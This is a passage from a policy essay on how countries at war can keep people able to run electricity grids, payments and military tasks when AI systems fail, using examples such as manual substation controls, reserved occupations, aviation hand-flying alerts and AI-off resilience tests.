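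The danger of lasting dependence also depends on whether the enemy can reach the AI. A data centre in the same city as the control room is exposed to the same missiles, so a heavy bombardment might leave the country with neither. The danger is greater if the AI runs in an allied country and its signals arrive by satellite or by cables that the enemy cannot cut.

What people can do when the AI fails depends on which older equipment and services remain. Soldiers could go back to field telephones because the army still had them, and bank customers could use a branch because it was still open. Where manual controls have been removed, an outage cuts off the power without giving operators any practice at running the system by hand, and the public will probably demand a more reliable AI system.

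A longer war strengthens whichever tendency is already under way. After a war of a few weeks, most operators would still remember their work, and the company would have had little time to reorganise around AI. Over several years, operators who regularly had to take over would become very good at it, while those who never did would lose much of their skill. A long war also gives engineers time to make AI systems harder to interrupt, so outages that kept people in practice in the first year may have stopped by the fourth.

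## How a human fallback can be kept through a war

When outages no longer keep a grid company's operators in practice, the company or the government has to arrange practice for them. It also has to keep equipment that people can run by hand, enough staff to run it, and procedures that match the network. No country is known to have done all this for an essential service that an AI system had taken over in wartime, so the evidence comes from cyber defence, aviation, payments and earlier wars.

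### Equipment with manual controls

A government can require local manual controls in every wartime purchase order, ask donors to supply them, and store working panels from scrapped substations. A manual handle probably adds little to the price of a breaker, but waiting for a model that has one could prolong a blackout. A workable rule would let the power company accept whatever equipment is available, as long as it records each site that has lost its manual controls and adds them later.

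In June 2016, after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors, US senators introduced the first version of a bill for a two-year pilot programme. The national laboratories and volunteer energy companies would look for ways to isolate the grid's most important control systems. A draft from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich listed "analog and non-digital control systems" and physical controls among the options to research and test. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources later pointed out in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did.

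The bill became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. The Office of Senator Jim Risch, in *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law* (2019), said it would build on Ukraine's experience with older, less networked equipment. But the law gave federal agencies no new power to regulate, and the committee's version authorised only $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The United States has tens of thousands of substations, so spending the whole sum on manual controls would have provided a few hundred dollars per substation at most.

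The Act led mainly to guidance. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists model designs for secure networks, a searchable table of more than 75 standards, a national engineering strategy, and 20 new categories of weakness in control systems. It does not list any manual backups installed in substations. The strategy encourages engineers to design systems that physically limit the damage from a cyberattack, which could include adding a hand-operated switch. By November 2024, five utilities were working with the programme on projects from substations to microgrids (small local networks), according to the Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024).

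Six years passed between the first bill and the strategy, which is longer than many wars. A country that wants manual controls during a war therefore needs to settle on a design beforehand or copy one that already works.

### Exempting operators and protecting teachers

Exempting essential workers from conscription keeps them at their jobs, or at least in the country. Each exemption deprives the army of a possible soldier, but a grid company may need only a few hundred control-room operators. Fraud and resentment are probably more serious problems. Ukraine tightened its criteria for critical employers in late 2024 after complaints that some companies had obtained the status without deserving it.

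Britain planned its exemptions before the Second World War, because so many skilled men had volunteered in the First that munitions factories ran short of them. Its Schedule of Reserved Occupations covered about five million men in listed trades, with a different minimum age for each trade. The schedule still failed to keep enough men in the coal mines. Some miners joined the forces and others left for better-paid factory work, so from December 1943 the government sent some conscripts to the mines instead of the forces. About 48,000 young men went, many chosen by ballot and most with no mining experience. An exemption therefore does little to keep workers who can earn much more elsewhere.

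If a government exempts from conscription only the people a service needs today, grid operators will lose their exemption once an AI system takes over the switching. To keep them, the rules would have to exempt people for their value as a fallback, which is harder to explain to families with a son at the front.

Teachers need the same protection, because an army short of experts will be tempted to take them. In the winter of 1942–43 the German air force took instructors and aircraft from its flying schools to supply the troops surrounded at Stalingrad, and lost many of both. By 1944 its new pilots had much less training than British and American ones, although fuel shortages were also a major cause.

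Training abroad avoids some of this pressure. From 1940 to 1945 Canada hosted a programme that trained more than 130,000 aircrew for Britain and other Commonwealth countries, out of reach of German bombers. Eurocontrol's plan for Ukraine's air traffic controllers is similar. Pilots could go straight to their squadrons, but grid operators, like controllers, would still need a course on their home network.

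### Deciding which skills to keep

Practising every task would be too expensive, so someone has to choose which ones to practise. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) suggests that army commanders draw a "competence line" by sorting tasks into those they give to machines, those that soldiers and machines share, and those that soldiers must be able to do without help. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers on that basis.

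A grid company could let the AI system forecast demand, have people and the system plan maintenance together, and require operators to restart a blacked-out district without the system's help. Dividing the tasks this way is easy, but the company would have to pay for training and let operators work slowly through a task that the AI system could finish in seconds. It would also have to resist giving the system more tasks whenever the software improved.

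Reid argues the point without reporting a trial. Some officers already agree with the principle. Siegel, in *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat*, quotes Colonel Ryan Bell of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division, who said of his soldiers and AI, "They still have to be able to fight without it." Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* draws a similar lesson from the M16 rifle, which soldiers received with no cleaning kits and little training. Rifles jammed in firefights, and the article argues that leaders must also learn what to do when AI fails.

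Airlines have more experience of keeping people in practice alongside automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, and the agency issued a second alert in 2017. Flying by hand gives up little because the pilot can switch the autopilot back on at any time. However, both alerts are only advice, and steering by hand does not exercise all the thinking skills that the 747 pilots had lost. For example, a pilot who hand-flies a route worked out by the flight computer gets no practice at navigating without it.

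Park and colleagues cite the alerts as a precedent for compulsory practice, and they simulated its effect with their model of skill and delegation. They set AI capability at 0.9 and required people to do a fixed share of their tasks without it:

| Tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10 per cent | 0.218 |
| 20 per cent | 0.305 |
| 30 per cent | 0.418 |
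| 40 per cent | 0.528 |

Even with no requirement, people got a little practice because the AI was unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

Requiring 20 per cent nearly doubled the final skill, but the simulated people, who began at about 0.8, still kept less than two-fifths of their skill. The paper's introduction claims that such a policy preserves most of it. Only the 40 per cent requirement left them above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

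They estimate that the 20 per cent policy would lose about a fifth of output on practice days, or 4 per cent overall if people practise one day in five. That seems too low for their model. If output is proportional to skill, people with a skill of 0.305 would produce about a third as much as an AI at 0.9, so each practice day would lose two-thirds of its output, or about 13 per cent overall. People who still had a skill of 0.8 would lose only about 11 per cent on a practice day. By this reckoning, practice would lose the least output at the start of a war, when it also seems least necessary.

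### Expiry dates on wartime delegation

The order that lets an AI system switch power lines could have an expiry date, after which it would lapse unless a named official renewed it. The official would then have to decide whether to keep using the system, whose contract might otherwise renew without a decision. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command already has a board that decides whether an AI agent may do a task unsupervised. If its approvals expired, such a board would have to decide again later, when the staff who used to do the task might be out of practice.

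Renewal paperwork takes officials' time during a war, and an expiry date could fall in the middle of an offensive. A short grace period would deal with the timing. A greater danger is that renewal becomes automatic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Ukraine's parliament has to renew martial law at regular intervals and has done so every time since the invasion.

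Those renewals may have been justified, since the war in Ukraine had not ended. But they suggest that an expiry date prompts a debate more reliably than it ends a power. An expiry date is weaker still if nobody can do the work by hand, because no minister will let a permission lapse if that would cause a blackout. The official who renews the order should therefore have to publish how well people managed without the AI system in the latest exercise. A bad result could oblige the company to train more operators before the next renewal, without requiring the system's withdrawal.

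### A test with the AI switched off

Governments already advise utilities to practise operating while cut off from other networks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance written with foreign partners on isolating vital control systems from all other networks during a crisis. An operator first identifies the systems and networks it needs to deliver its vital service. It then identifies critical customers, such as military sites, and sets a target for what they need, for example in megawatts. Next, it finds every outside connection, plans how to cut it, and keeps a paper copy of the plan. The agency recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies between them.

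American advice is similar. CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* says CISA expects operators to practice switching to manual operation in exercises and drills.

This advice concerns networks, not AI. An AI system that runs on a computer inside the control room would carry on after the company had cut every outside cable. The company could pass an isolation test without a single person planning a switching sequence. A test of human fallback capacity has to switch off the local AI as well, and should record three figures:

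- **Service kept:** the share of normal service that people provide, with hospitals, water pumps and other vital users counted separately.
- **Time to reach it:** the hours between switching off the AI and reaching that level.
- **Endurance:** how long the staff can sustain it.

Suppose one company restores 90 per cent of its service in three hours but exhausts its operators in two days, while another takes 12 hours to restore 60 per cent but can keep going for two months. The first would cope better with a brief software fault, but the second would be safer if the AI system needed a month of repairs. The government can also use the measured share of service kept to estimate withdrawal cost.

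A company can easily overestimate how long its staff could sustain manual operation if it only tests them in a short exercise. If manual operation needs 20 people on duty at all times, 40 people can cover a day in two 12-hour shifts. But a week has 168 hours, so with a 40-hour working week the company needs 4.2 people for each post, or 84 in total, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with 40 operators would pass a one-day test but struggle to keep going by the second week.

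If the company puts its best veterans on shift for the test, it will learn little about how an ordinary shift would perform. At least one crew should consist of people who joined after the AI system arrived, since they will eventually be the only ones left.

Live tests can go wrong, as in 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of its ability to cope with a loss of outside power. A grid company could start on a simulator, then switch off the AI in one district on a quiet night, with the AI ready to take over again. During a war it could also treat every real failure of the AI as a test and record the same figures, which takes almost no extra work.

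A large live test is possible with enough preparation. On 8 February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the power system they shared with Russia and Belarus. They ran their grids on their own for about a day to test whether they could keep the frequency stable, then joined the continental European system. The whole project took years and cost about €1.6 billion. It shows that governments will give up a connection they have long relied on when they fear how an enemy might use it, although it did not test whether people could work without computers.

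### Cash and offline payments in the Nordic countries

Card and phone payments had almost replaced cash in Sweden and Norway before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion made both governments more worried about sabotage and war, and they have since tried to preserve cash and create other ways to pay when networks fail.

Norway strengthened its law in October 2024 so that most shops must accept cash, and the authorities can penalise those that refuse. In 2021 Swedish law began requiring the largest banks to maintain cash services across the country. In November 2024 Sweden began sending households a booklet on crisis and war that advised keeping enough cash for at least a week.

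Sweden's central bank also worked with banks, card companies and retailers to let people buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card when shops lose their data connection, and aimed to have this in place by 1 July 2026. In an offline payment, the shop's terminal checks the card's chip and the PIN, stores the transaction and sends it to the bank later. The bank can't check the customer's balance during the purchase, so somebody has to bear the loss if the money is not there. Finland has prepared a system of reserve accounts through which customers could keep making everyday payments if their own bank's systems failed.

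By 2026, Norway's strengthened duty to accept cash was in force and Sweden's target date for offline card payments had arrived. Neither the law nor the target shows how well people would cope in a war. Only cash comes close to a human fallback, because a shop assistant can take it without a data connection or computer. Cash still needs drivers to deliver banknotes, staff who can count change, and customers who keep some at home. Offline cards and reserve accounts replace one automatic system with another, as a second AI supplier would.

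None of these payment systems depended on AI, but they show governments paying for a less efficient method in peacetime because they expect an enemy to attack the better one. Ukraine did something similar during the war. From late 2022, its central bank had banks equip more than a thousand branches with generators and backup communications so they could serve customers during blackouts, which kept both the staff and the equipment working.

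### Whether a country at war can afford the practice

All this practice uses up time and people when a country can least spare them, and the sacrifice could be large. Ceder reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank gave the figure at a conference, and Ceder does not explain how anyone compared the quality of the work. Even if Eubank exaggerated tenfold, a commander would be reluctant to give up that speed one day a week.

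Rivals may not make the same sacrifice. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* quotes another American general, Jeth Rey, as saying that the Army defends its network at human speed while "our adversaries are doing it at machine speed". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a related temptation to stop checking AI systems continuously when operations move fast. If forces under pressure neglect checks that could prevent mistakes within days, they will probably also neglect training that may not help them for years.

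People can practice some kinds of work without slowing the AI. An analyst can study the same data unaided while the agent does, then compare their answers. The army loses the analyst's time but none of the agent's output, and it may catch some of the agent's errors. This would not work for grid switching, where a person and an agent cannot both control the same breaker.

AI may also free up some time for practice. In the exercise Bell described to Siegel, AI helped his brigade issue its orders about 72 hours earlier than usual, and the battalions used the extra time to rehearse. A commander could set aside some of the time saved for rehearsing without AI, though one under attack would have other uses for it.

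A company can also concentrate the practice in a small protected group. Suppose it has 100 operators and can do up to a fifth of its work without AI. If it spreads that manual work evenly, everyone ends up with a skill of about 0.3 in the simulation. If 20 operators instead run one district entirely by hand, they come close to full skill under the same equations, as long as they stay in the job and their managers stop them from delegating. Twenty experts could keep a reduced service going and teach the others, which 100 people with a third of the necessary skill probably could not. But they would be too few to run the whole grid around the clock, and a single missile could kill most of them if they worked in the same building.

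Allies can help by training operators outside the war zone and lending instructors. Governments can also limit the list of services that need a human fallback. Water, hospital power and emergency calls should come first, because people die quickly without them. An AI system that schedules road repairs can go without a human fallback until the war is over.

These replies are less convincing at the front. An air-defence crew can't switch off its AI while missiles are approaching, so it can only practise working without it once the army rotates the crew to the rear, which a badly outnumbered army may never manage. A rival that skips this training could have an advantage in a war of a few weeks, but in a longer war its crews would be in worse trouble if jamming cut off their AI or the software failed.
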